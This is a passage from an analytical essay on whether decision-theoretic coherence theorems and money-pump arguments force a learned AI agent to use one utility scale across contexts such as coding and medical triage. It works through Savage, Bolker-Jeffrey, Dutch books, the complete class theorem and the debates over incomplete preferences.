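Savage needs P3 and P4 because he defines belief through bets. E is more probable than F to the agent if it would rather have a prize depend on E than on F. P3 ensures that the prize is worth having in every state, and P4 ensures that the agent prefers to bet on the same event whatever the prize. Dividing events finely enough then turns these comparisons into numerical probabilities. Each act becomes a lottery over outcomes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities.

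Without P3, a person's choices may not show which event she thinks more likely. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers lemonade to cocoa in hot weather and cocoa to lemonade in cold weather. She would rather get lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold than the reverse, whichever weather she thinks more likely.

P4 can fail even when every state has the same ranking of outcomes. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to coding and triage prompts. A small improvement is worth 1 to it in either task, but a large one is worth 2 in coding and 5 in triage. The model is therefore indifferent about which task the small improvement depends on, but prefers the large one to depend on triage. Its preferences about the small improvement imply that the two kinds of prompt are equally probable, while its preferences about the large one imply that triage is more probable.

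P3 and P4 allow utilities in one state to be a constant multiple of those in another, because the multiple changes neither the ranking of outcomes within a state nor the ranking of events for any prize. They therefore let the scale of utility vary between contexts, but not the exchange rates.

Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) shows that, with finitely many states, this leaves enough freedom to describe every agent that obeys Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, such as equal probabilities for all states, and to attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utility. Choices do not even show which states an agent rules out. A model may be indifferent to what it does on prompts in Latin because it is certain that none will come, or because it values all its possible answers to them equally. Baccelli argues that no stricter version of the axioms would solve the problem.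 What remains is a separate cardinal scale within each state that matters to the agent's choices. He likens this to social choice theory when one person's scale cannot be compared with another's.

The assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state is a convention, and treating it as a fact can lead to bad decisions. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, describes an insurer whose customers can influence their own risks. The insurer may predict a customer's present choices correctly but attribute them to the wrong combination of beliefs and utilities. When new information calls for a new contract, the insurer may then offer one that the customer accepts but that doesn't induce the precautions the insurer is counting on.

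Describing outcomes in more detail, such as replacing "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather", also makes P3 easier to satisfy. But Savage requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. If the states are contexts, one such act would be a policy that responds to a request for a software patch by producing a correct diagnosis of a patient. It is unclear what would count as a learned agent's preference about that policy.

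### Jeffrey and Bolker: a looser scale

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such impossible acts. The agent ranks propositions, such as "a coding prompt arrives and the patch passes every test", and has a probability P and a utility V for each. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that theories based on gambles may require a person to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's theory lets her keep her actual beliefs about what causes what. It replaces the independence axiom with a much weaker averaging axiom, which places "A or B" between A and B in the ranking.

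With less information about preferences, the theory determines less. Let T be a proposition that is true whatever happens. Bolker proved that P′ and V′ represent the same preferences as P and V exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A that the agent considers possible,

V′(A) = (a·V(A) + b) / (c·V(A) + d) and P′(A) = P(A)·(c·V(A) + d).

The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, which preserves the order of preference; c·V(T) + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1; and c·V(A) + d > 0 for every such A, which keeps them positive. If c is 0, the formulas reduce to V′ = aV + b and P′ = P, which is the usual freedom to choose a unit and a zero for utility. If c is not 0, the probabilities change along with the utilities.

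Suppose an agent thinks a day is equally likely to go well or badly, and assigns utilities of 1 and −1 to these outcomes. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, the multiplier c·V + d is 3/2 for a good day and 1/2 for a bad one, which gives the following values.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day goes well | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| The day goes badly | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
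| It goes one way or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both descriptions put the three propositions in the same order but space them differently. In the original, the uncertain day is exactly halfway between the good day and the bad one. In the new description, it is 2/3 below the good day and 2 above the bad one, so one gap is three times the other. These utilities are more than ordinal, since not every increasing function of them represents the same preferences, but they are not cardinal, because the agent's preferences do not fix the ratio of two differences. The preferences do not fix the agent's probabilities either. Setting c to −1/2 instead gives the good day a probability of 1/4, so two accurate descriptions of one agent can differ on which event it thinks more likely.

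The essay *Probability is real and value is complex* explains the result with a diagram in which each proposition is an arrow. The arrow extends P, the proposition's probability, to the right and P·V upwards, so its slope is the proposition's utility, V. The arrow for the disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows. Stretching, shearing or rotating the whole diagram preserves the order of the slopes, as long as the change does not reflect the diagram or turn any arrow past the vertical.

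The essay's example is a traveller who may go left or right in one of two equally likely worlds. In one world, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In the other, the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. If her choice is no evidence about which world she is in, going left has a utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25. Under the transformation in the table, the utilities become about 0.22 and −0.29, so she still goes left. But her choice is now evidence about which world she is in, because the probability of the first world is 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right.

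But rescaling the utilities in only one context can change the agent's preferences between contexts. A partial pass in coding had a utility of 2, and a correct diagnosis in triage had a utility of 4. Multiplying the coding utilities by 5 raises the partial pass to 10 and reverses the agent's preference between "a coding prompt arrives and I partly succeed" and "a triage prompt arrives and I diagnose correctly". Jeffrey's theory excludes this change because its completeness axiom covers comparisons between contexts.

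Utility in Jeffrey's theory does become cardinal if it is unbounded both above and below, because c·V + d then stays positive for every proposition only if c is 0. Theories based on arbitrary gambles exclude unbounded utility, since one could combine ever better outcomes into a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory can allow it because it has no such gambles. Broome cautions that nobody has an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded. He adds that unbounded utility need not mean extreme desirability, because one can redescribe a utility function unbounded on only one side as a bounded one.

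Another remedy is to add facts about belief. The philosopher James Joyce accepts that preferences alone should not determine probabilities and suggests adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely than others. A reply to *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* likewise treats this looseness as a built-in form of imprecise probability, which such additions can remove. On this approach, the scale depends partly on facts about the agent beyond its preferences.

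The axioms that determine probability are also hard to defend without assuming the result. Bolker's impartiality axiom concerns two incompatible propositions that the agent values equally. To test whether they are equally probable, one can join each to a third proposition that is better or worse and compare the results. The axiom requires every suitable third proposition to give the same answer. As Broome points out, this tests probability only if the value of a combined proposition is a probability-weighted average, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. He finds the same fault in Savage's P4. The encyclopedia quotes Jeffrey's own defence of impartiality: "The axiom is there because we need it". So although neither theorem has cardinal utility as a formal premise, part of the case for their axioms relies on expected utility.

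### Dutch books: a common unit of money

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She pays $1.20 for both and gets back $1. She is safe from such losses only if the prices at which she will buy or sell obey the rules of probability. The conclusion of the Dutch book argument is that her degrees of belief must obey them too.

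The step from prices to beliefs assumes that money is worth the same in every state. Let p be her probability of rain, and let a dollar be worth r to her in rain and s in dry weather. A ticket bought at price q gains her 1 − q dollars if it rains and loses her q dollars if it does not. For stakes small enough that each dollar won or lost matters equally, the ticket is fairly priced when

p·r·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·s·q, so that q = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·s].

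If a dollar is worth the same to her in rain as in dry weather (r = s), the price she will pay for the rain ticket is her probability of rain. If she thinks the chance of rain is 50% but a dollar is worth three times as much to her in rain, she will pay 75 cents for the rain ticket and 25 cents for the no-rain ticket. These prices add up to $1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But anyone who reads the prices as her probabilities will wrongly conclude that she thinks rain is 75% likely.

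Financial markets use prices of this kind. A comment on *Probability is real and value is complex* points to the "risk-neutral" probabilities that traders use to value derivatives. They follow the ordinary rules of probability, but they combine the chance of an event with the value of money if it happens.

Rescaling the value of money in each state does not remove the sure loss. The woman who bought two tickets for 60 cents each loses 20 cents in rain and 20 cents in dry weather, and multiplying each loss by a positive number still leaves two losses. The argument therefore gives her a reason to have consistent prices but does not settle how much a dollar matters in each state. It also applies only to goods that pay out in every state, so a learned agent needs some equivalent of money in both coding and triage before anyone can offer it such bets.

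### The complete class theorem: a loss function as the starting point

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay also mentions the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. This result is the closest to what coherence arguments need, because dominance is part of the theorem. The theorem starts from a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each action is in each possible state. A policy's risk in a state is its average loss there, since its actions may depend on noisy observations or on chance. One policy dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states, and the available policies are a finite list and all their mixtures. Then a policy is undominated exactly when it has the lowest weighted average risk for some set of positive weights on the states. The weights add up to 1, and statisticians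 call them a *prior*, as if they were the agent's beliefs before it sees any evidence.

Now multiply the loss in each state θ by a positive number k(θ). Every policy's risk in θ grows by the same factor, so no comparison within a state changes and the same policies remain undominated. A policy that was best with weights π(θ) is now best with weights proportional to π(θ)/k(θ), because each factor cancels:

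Σ [π(θ)/k(θ)]·[k(θ)·R(θ)] = Σ π(θ)·R(θ),

where R(θ) is the policy's risk in state θ.

In this example, the states are coding and triage, and limited computing time allows four policies. The table gives their risks before and after tripling the losses in triage.

| Policy | Coding risk | Triage risk | Average, equal weights | Triage risk, tripled | New average, equal weights | New average, weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
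|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

B dominates D both before and after the triage losses are tripled, and nothing dominates A, B or C in either case. With equal weights on coding and triage, tripling those losses changes the best policy from B to C. Raising the weight on coding to 3/4 makes B best again. The theorem's "prior" therefore combines belief with importance, so an observer who sees a model follow B cannot tell whether it treats the two kinds of prompt as equally likely, or treats coding prompts as three times as likely and gives triage losses three times the weight.

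The theorem assumes a cardinal scale for losses within each context, because a policy's risk is an average of losses, and a ranking of losses does not determine which policy has the lower average. It does not assume a common scale across contexts.

The theorem still has some implications across contexts. A model that wastes computing time may end up with D when it could have had B. An undominated policy always fits some rate of exchange between coding and triage, but it may fit many. With the original losses, for example, B is best for any coding weight from 1/3 to 2/3. A model could also reach an undominated policy without weighing the tasks against each other. The weights would then be only an observer's summary of the model's behavior.

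### Do coherence theorems exist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem, including these, shows that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. AI safety writers have claimed that coherence theorems show this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker each prove that preferences obeying certain axioms have a certain representation, and none of their theorems concerns losses. According to Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Savage used an informal dominance condition to motivate his separability axiom and P3, but that motivation does not prove anything about what happens to agents that violate them. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain betting prices, not preferences in general. The complete class theorem concerns dominance,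 but it applies only after a loss function has ranked every possible outcome within each state, so it cannot show that an agent without such a ranking will do badly.

Some readers objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, in which a coherence theorem shows that avoiding "shooting yourself in the foot" in some sense requires some corresponding coherence property. This reader thought it important that the definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as a self-inflicted loss, and would have counted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a coherence theorem. Another argued that a name for a rough category of theorems should not depend on whether the arguments built on them succeed.

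Thornley answered that his definition matches common usage, and that the argument also fails under the looser one. He argued that whatever kinds of loss and coherence one specifies, either no such theorem exists or the theorem is too weak to support the conclusion that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. He did not mind others using the name as they liked.

His answer holds for the theorems considered here, though his critics have a fair point about the word. For Dutch books, the coherence property is that betting prices behave like probabilities; for dominated policies, it is that some weights on the states make the policy best. Both properties still hold when each context has its own unit of value, because dominance only compares results within a state. The theorems that fix a relative scale get it from completeness and the other preference axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant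 to show that violating those axioms leads to losses, but they need further assumptions about how the agent plans and chooses.

The table shows where each theorem's scale comes from and what happens when you multiply the utilities or losses in each context by a different positive number.

| Theorem | Assumption about scale | Effect of rescaling each context separately |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, applied within each context | None: the scale is a result | No preference changes |
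| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, applied to lotteries across contexts | None, but the agent must have preferences between such lotteries | Some preferences between contexts reverse |
| Savage, with contexts as states | The scale is a result, but its being the same in every state is a convention | No preference changes if the probabilities shift to compensate |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | None: utility is cardinal only if it is unbounded above and below, or with added axioms | Some preferences between contexts reverse; only the joint changes to P and V described above are harmless |
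| Dutch book | Money is worth the same in every state, if prices are to reveal beliefs | Sure losses remain sure losses, but fair prices no longer equal beliefs |
| Complete class | A cardinal loss within each state | Dominance does not change, and the prior absorbs the factors |

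## Whether money pumps force one scale across contexts

The case for a single scale is strongest when an agent pays for everything out of one budget. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives Robert, a hospital administrator, $100 million to spend. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could reverse both decisions, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. He can make a similar improvement whenever he turns down a way to save lives in one department while paying more per life in another. So if he saves as many lives as possible, his spending fits a single price per life across the hospital, even though he doesn't value money itself.

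The argument also works if Robert values some lives more than others. Suppose the children's ward saves two 10-year-olds with money that would have saved eight 70-year-olds, giving up four older patients per child. The emergency department trades the other way, giving up one child to save two older patients. If the ward trades once and the emergency department trades twice, the hospital saves the same number of children as before and four fewer older patients.

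If the departments are contexts, Robert needs a single exchange rate across them. But the argument requires that money can move between departments, that a child's life counts the same in each, and that the options are small compared with the budget. Yudkowsky notes that if Robert has only $4 million left, he may have to pass up a $5 million programme that would save 15 lives and settle for one that saves 8. If donors forbade transfers, two departments could pay different prices per life indefinitely. And if one department saved lives while another relieved pain, moving money between them would produce more of one and less of the other, so neither plan would dominate.

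### Arbitrage between two contexts

An agent whose exchange rates differ between contexts can lose goods that it carries between them. Suppose an agent can trade expert code reviews for hours of computing time. It values a review at 3 hours while it works on pacemaker software, but at 1 hour while it works on a prototype.

| Step | Reviews held | Hours held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 |
| Buys a review for 2.9 hours while working on the pacemaker | 1 | 0.1 |
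| Sells the review for 1.1 hours while working on the prototype | 0 | 1.2 |

Each trade is good at the rate the agent uses for it. But the agent ends up with 1.8 fewer hours and no extra reviews, which is worse at either rate.

Context-dependent rescaling does not allow a loss like this. Suppose the agent values a review at 3 hours in both contexts, so its utility is u = 3 · reviews + hours, and it multiplies u by a positive number a(x) in each context x. Even if a(x) is a thousand times larger for the pacemaker, the agent accepts a trade only if it raises u. After any series of accepted trades, u is higher than at the start, so the agent cannot have fewer hours and no more reviews. Agents that differ only in a(x) accept the same trades, so a pump made of such trades gives no reason to prefer one value of a(x) over another.

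The multiplier matters when a single choice covers both contexts. Suppose an agent has to divide computing time between coding and triage. During a coding task, it treats one unit of coding improvement as worth five units of triage improvement, but during triage it values a unit of each equally. Someone could then run the same arbitrage on it, with improvements in place of reviews and hours. To prevent this, the agent must use the same multiplier whenever it weighs coding against triage, but any constant multiplier will do. An agent that never makes such choices is not exposed.

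An agent that knows about both offers in advance can avoid the original arbitrage. While working on the pacemaker, it foresees that it will sell the review for 1.1 hours when it moves to the prototype. It is therefore choosing between ending up with 3 hours and ending up with 1.2, so it refuses to buy the review.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson studies agents with foresight. He requires that the agent know the whole series of offers from the start, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. His agents use *backward induction*, which means they predict what they would choose at the last step, use that prediction to decide the step before, and work back to the present. Agents who reason this way avoid the usual pump against cyclic preferences, so Gustafsson constructs another. Suppose an agent holds A, and prefers A to B,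 B to C, and C to A. It receives up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. The first is to keep A for a small fee, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Its choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. Its choice at the first is then between B and keeping A for the fee, so it pays the fee. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

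A similar scheme works on the agent with two exchange rates. Suppose it is working on the pacemaker and holds one review and one hour, which together are worth 4 hours to it. It knows that once it moves to the prototype, someone will offer 1.1 hours for the review, and it will accept, leaving it with 2.1 hours. It will therefore give up half an hour now to have the later offer cancelled, which leaves it with a review and half an hour, worth 3.5 hours. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the review and the whole hour.

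Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout a money pump, but this agent's exchange rate changes between trades. One could therefore also see the lost half hour as the result of a disagreement between two agents, one for each project. If the agent could commit in advance to not trading the review away, it would lose nothing.

### What avoiding dominance delivers

The complete class theorem implies that an agent that chooses an undominated policy behaves as if it gave each context some weight. With two contexts, one can see why by plotting each available policy as a point, with its expected value in coding on the horizontal axis and its expected value in triage on the vertical axis.

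1. If the agent can mix policies, the points form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it.
2. Suppose the agent chooses an undominated policy π. Then no available policy is better than π in both contexts, so the region contains no point that is both above π and to its right.
3. The points above and to the right of π also form a convex set. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a straight line between them, and here the line passes through π.
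4. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the set above and to the right. Every policy on the line therefore has the same value of w₁ · (coding value) + w₂ · (triage value), where neither weight is negative, and no available policy has a higher value.

If the line falls by two units of triage for each unit of coding, coding has twice the weight of triage. With more than two contexts, a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane replaces the line.

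Three conditions limit this result. First, each context needs its own cardinal scale, since the points are expected values.

Second, the agent must be able to mix policies. Suppose it has three policies, with coding and triage values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Without mixing, neither of the first two dominates the third. But no weighting of coding and triage makes the third policy the best, because if the weights add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. With mixing, an even mixture of the first two gives (5, 5), which dominates the third.

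Third, a context may get a weight of zero unless the available policies are a finite list of policies and mixtures of them. If the region is a quarter of a circle with radius 1, no policy dominates the one at (1, 0), but that policy is best only if triage has a weight of zero.

The weights also describe only one choice among whole policies. Next month the agent may face different options and choose an undominated policy that fits different weights. The change in weights is wasteful if the gains in the two months add up, as lives saved in two departments do, and the agent could have moved resources between the months.

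The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that uses similar mathematics, with people in place of contexts. Suppose the preferences of a society and of each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that the society is indifferent between two options when all its members are, and prefers one option to another when some members do and the rest are indifferent. Then the society maximises a positively weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights because, like the prior in the complete class theorem, they depend on how each person's utilities are scaled.

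Unlike the dominance argument, Harsanyi's theorem applies one set of weights to every choice. It can do so because it assumes that the society has complete preferences over all lotteries. The dominance argument can establish a single scale across contexts only if someone shows that an agent without complete preferences will suffer losses.

### Completeness

The agent whose preferences settle only that its coding multiplier is between 1 and 10 is a simple case of a general result. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. An agent's preferences then correspond to a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities instead of a single one. If the states are contexts, each member of the set is one way of weighing the contexts against each other.

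The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such agents in 1997. Let A be policy 1 (a full pass and a referral) and B be policy 2 (a partial pass and a correct diagnosis), between which the agent has a preferential gap. Let A⁻ be A with slightly worse referrals, worth 0.1 less in triage. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between A⁻ and B. If it starts with A, it may swap A for B, since it does not prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A⁻, since it does not prefer B to A⁻, which leaves it with worse referrals than it started with and no gain in return.

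But the agent's preferences never required it to make either swap. Thornley uses this fact to defend incomplete preferences. He proposes a rule under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A⁻ and keep B.

Thornley argues that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its later choices. Suppose it turns down X and then must choose between Y and Z. With foresight, it would have turned down X only if at least one of these was not worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so the agent would not have turned down X.

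Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. He holds that a choice should depend only on the options that the agent can still reach, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. He argues that once the agent has given up A, the fact that it used to have A gives it no reason to refuse A⁻. In his view, the mistake was the first swap, which a cautious agent would have refused because it could lead to something worse than A but not to anything better.

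He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. Let A⁻⁻ be slightly worse than A⁻, and let B⁻ be slightly worse than B, with gaps between every version of A and every version of B. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers in turn: A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻. Accepting any of them ends the series. The agent reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer, it might take B⁻ or keep A, since it prefers neither.
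- At the third, it takes B, because refusing could leave it with B⁻ and could not lead to anything it prefers to B.
- At the second, it might take A⁻⁻ or go on to B.
- At the first, it takes A⁻, because refusing could leave it with A⁻⁻ and could not lead to anything it prefers to A⁻.

The agent ends with A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Thornley's rule prevents this loss too, because an agent that has refused A⁻ will not take A⁻⁻, and one that has refused B will not take B⁻. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, neither of which is worse than A⁻, and the agent has no reason to accept the worse offers.

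Thornley's and Gustafsson's answers differ partly because they ask different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, so he considers the likelihood of meeting a money pump irrelevant. Coherence arguments about AI are meant to predict behaviour, and an agent can follow Thornley's rule whether or not rationality allows it to consider options it no longer has. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A language model that starts each session afresh lacks this record unless its developers provide it, so it could swap A for B in one session and B for A⁻ in the next. Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences does work for modelling AI behaviour, but he does not argue for this.

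Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves formal results about a rule close to Thornley's, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, rules out any that it previously ranked below another of them, and picks from the rest. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. The results hold even if the agent's preferences are not transitive, as long as they stay the same from step to step and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

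The results hold for agents that pick a plan that looks best at each step, without predicting whether they will depart from it later, and for agents that use backward induction. Only the result for the first kind of agent requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after the event.

An agent can therefore leave its coding multiplier unsettled between 1 and 10 and still avoid dominated plans. But if its earlier choices restrict its later ones, it might gradually come to behave as if it had settled on one multiplier. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it does not happen when the agent can take all its future choices into account. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this does not show that it prefers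 hay.

Petersen proves limits on how complete the agent's preferences can become when it meets choices it had not conceived of. Its preferences don't become any more complete if no new options appear, and if some do, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another permanently limits how complete its preferences can become.

What the mule does after setting off matters for prediction, as does what it could have chosen. An agent that has adopted a plan may behave just like an agent with a fixed multiplier for as long as the plan lasts. But if someone restarts it and offers the same choice, it may adopt a plan that fits another multiplier. So we would expect such an agent to be consistent within a run and sometimes inconsistent between runs. An agent with a single scale would be consistent in both cases, except where options tie.

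### An incentive to settle the scale

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, reversing a view Wentworth had published four years earlier. In their example, two people named John and David share a pizza and swap its topping only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. One can think of coding and triage similarly, as two interests inside one agent, each with a veto.

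John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though two swaps would get them pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the two sign a contract to give up some of their vetoes, using chance to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same.

Suppose the pair expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the mushroom swaps. A coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto on the pepperoni swaps. On average, 20 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair end up with 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas.

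Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another but cannot compare a third option with either. The agent with an unsettled coding multiplier is one such agent, because it prefers A to A⁻ and cannot compare B with either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such agents have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are stable.

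They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The two people look only one swap ahead when they trade but plan far ahead when they sign the contract. If the two expect different offers, there may be no contract that both want. They may also take a topping in order to trade it later, in which case its value changes with time and information.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the inconsistency in planning may be realistic, because a designer or the training process could shape an agent's preferences in advance and leave the agent to trade without looking ahead. For a learned agent, this may be the most plausible form of the argument. If developers train a model on coding and triage with a shared computing budget and reward its total performance, they may remove the vetoes without the model negotiating a contract.

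Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Petersen's position differs from Wentworth and Lorell's partly in what it assumes an agent does when it has no preference between two options. Wentworth and Lorell's agent always keeps what it has, while Petersen's may choose either option and compares whole plans. If two plans differ only in that one replaces mushroom with pepperoni, an agent that follows Petersen's rule will not choose the plan that leaves it with mushroom. So the waste comes from combining preferential gaps with a habit of refusing swaps, and an agent can avoid it by changing the habit.

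Even if the incentive is real, it does not reveal a scale the agent already had. Wentworth and Lorell describe the choice among possible contracts as a bargaining problem, and the probabilities in a contract depend on the offers the parties expect. If they expected 80 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni instead of 40, David would give up his veto with probability 1/4. If a learned agent acquired its coding multiplier this way, the multiplier would depend on the agent's mix of training tasks.

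### Continuity

The continuity axiom rules out agents that give one kind of value absolute priority, such as the model that would never risk a patient's death for any other gain. Bales takes an argument against such agents from Gustafsson. Suppose the model would pay a penny for a full pass on its coding tests instead of a partial one. A full pass minus a penny is then better than a partial pass, which is better than a full pass with any risk of a death. The model will therefore pay the same penny to remove a risk of a death whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the model gets something it wants for its penny and does not suffer a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson also considers it not quite a money-pump argument.

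Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid quasi-exploitation. He imagines a system designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. This system would accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of that suffering, but it would not be easy to swindle. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether another use of the £100 was more likely to bring infinite value.

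An agent with absolute priorities can avoid every dominated policy. Suppose it compares policies first by their value in triage, and by their value in coding only when they tie. It will then always prefer a policy that is better in one context and worse in none, either on the first comparison or on the tie-break. Such an agent can have a cardinal scale within each context but no finite exchange rate between the two. It corresponds to an end point of the quarter circle, where one context has no weight.

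An observer could easily mistake the agent for one that cared only about triage. Nearly every use of computing time might slightly change how well triage goes, so policies would hardly ever tie on triage, and the agent's coding preferences would hardly ever affect its choices.

Bales suggests that one could use formal models without the continuity axiom, though he worries that they are less informative about how an agent will behave. A developer could instead keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption, but would then wrongly expect this agent to let a large enough coding benefit outweigh a small enough risk to a patient.

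### Independence

Yudkowsky's pump against the Allais preferences works on someone who does not look ahead, and Gustafsson gives a version that works even on someone who does. Suppose a coin toss will give a man with these preferences either nothing or a 90% chance of $5 million, which amounts to a 45% chance overall. He knows that if he wins the toss, someone will offer him $1 million for his gamble and he will accept. So he effectively has a 50% chance of $1 million, which he likes less than the 45% chance of $5 million. He will therefore pay a penny before the toss to cancel the later offer. Whatever happens, he ends up a penny worse off than if he had kept the penny and then turned down the $1 million.

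This argument shows that mixing the same third lottery into two options should not reverse a preference between them, but the axiom also requires that the preference remain. An agent that prefers one option could still be indifferent between the two mixtures, or have a preferential gap between them. Gustafsson rules out indifference with a further principle, that a lottery gets worse if one of its prizes gets slightly worse. He relies on completeness to rule out the gap, so anyone who rejects his money pump for completeness can also reject this step. His argument for transitivity also relies on completeness, but his argument against cycles that contain a strict preference does not.

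Decision-tree separability also matters when independence applies to choices across contexts. Suppose a model prefers to treat the two equally qualified loan applicants alike. Only one will apply, and each is equally likely to. The model already has a policy of rejecting the second, so it prefers a policy of rejecting the first as well. But once the first applies, the second no longer can, and a model that evaluates only the outcomes it can still bring about may now prefer to approve the loan. If it predicted this change, it would pay in advance to bind itself to a rejection, just as the man paid to cancel the offer.

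A model that simply carries out its policy would not need to pay. Gustafsson argues that keeping to a plan in this way has its own problems as an account of rational choice, but it may describe learned agents fairly accurately. Training adjusts a policy as a whole, and the trained model may then respond to each prompt without reevaluating that policy.

### The pressure on a trained agent

Whether training removes inconsistent exchange rates depends partly on the drawbacks of removing them, and Bales describes several. Developers who work on consistency could have put that effort into another skill, such as financial reasoning, that might protect the system better. Exact expected-utility maximisation is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. The agent can use a coarser description, but then it misses some of the world's complexity.

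Bales also considers whether intelligence makes exploitation more likely. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, and he suggests this may be because more intelligent agents have more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. Similarly, an agent that distinguishes more contexts has more exchange rates between them to keep consistent. There are 45 pairs among 10 contexts and 4,950 among 100.

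An agent may not even want its successors to be consistent. In Bales's example, an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it helps to train a successor with transitive preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers worse. An agent with two exchange rates has the same problem. Suppose it values a review at 3 hours in pacemaker work and 1 hour in prototype work, and gives its successor a rate of 2 hours in both. The successor will give up 1.5 hours for a review of the prototype, when the original agent would give up at most 1. It will also refuse to give up 2.5 hours for a review of the pacemaker software, when the original agent would give up as many as 3.

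Bales therefore expects AI systems to be only approximately consistent, and perhaps mainly in the situations they meet most often or where others are most likely to exploit them. If an agent divides its own computing time between coding and triage every hour, trading one off against the other at inconsistent rates will reduce its total output, and training can detect and correct that loss. There is no such loss for training to correct in a model that only answers prompts one at a time.

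## Stable preferences and how outcomes are described

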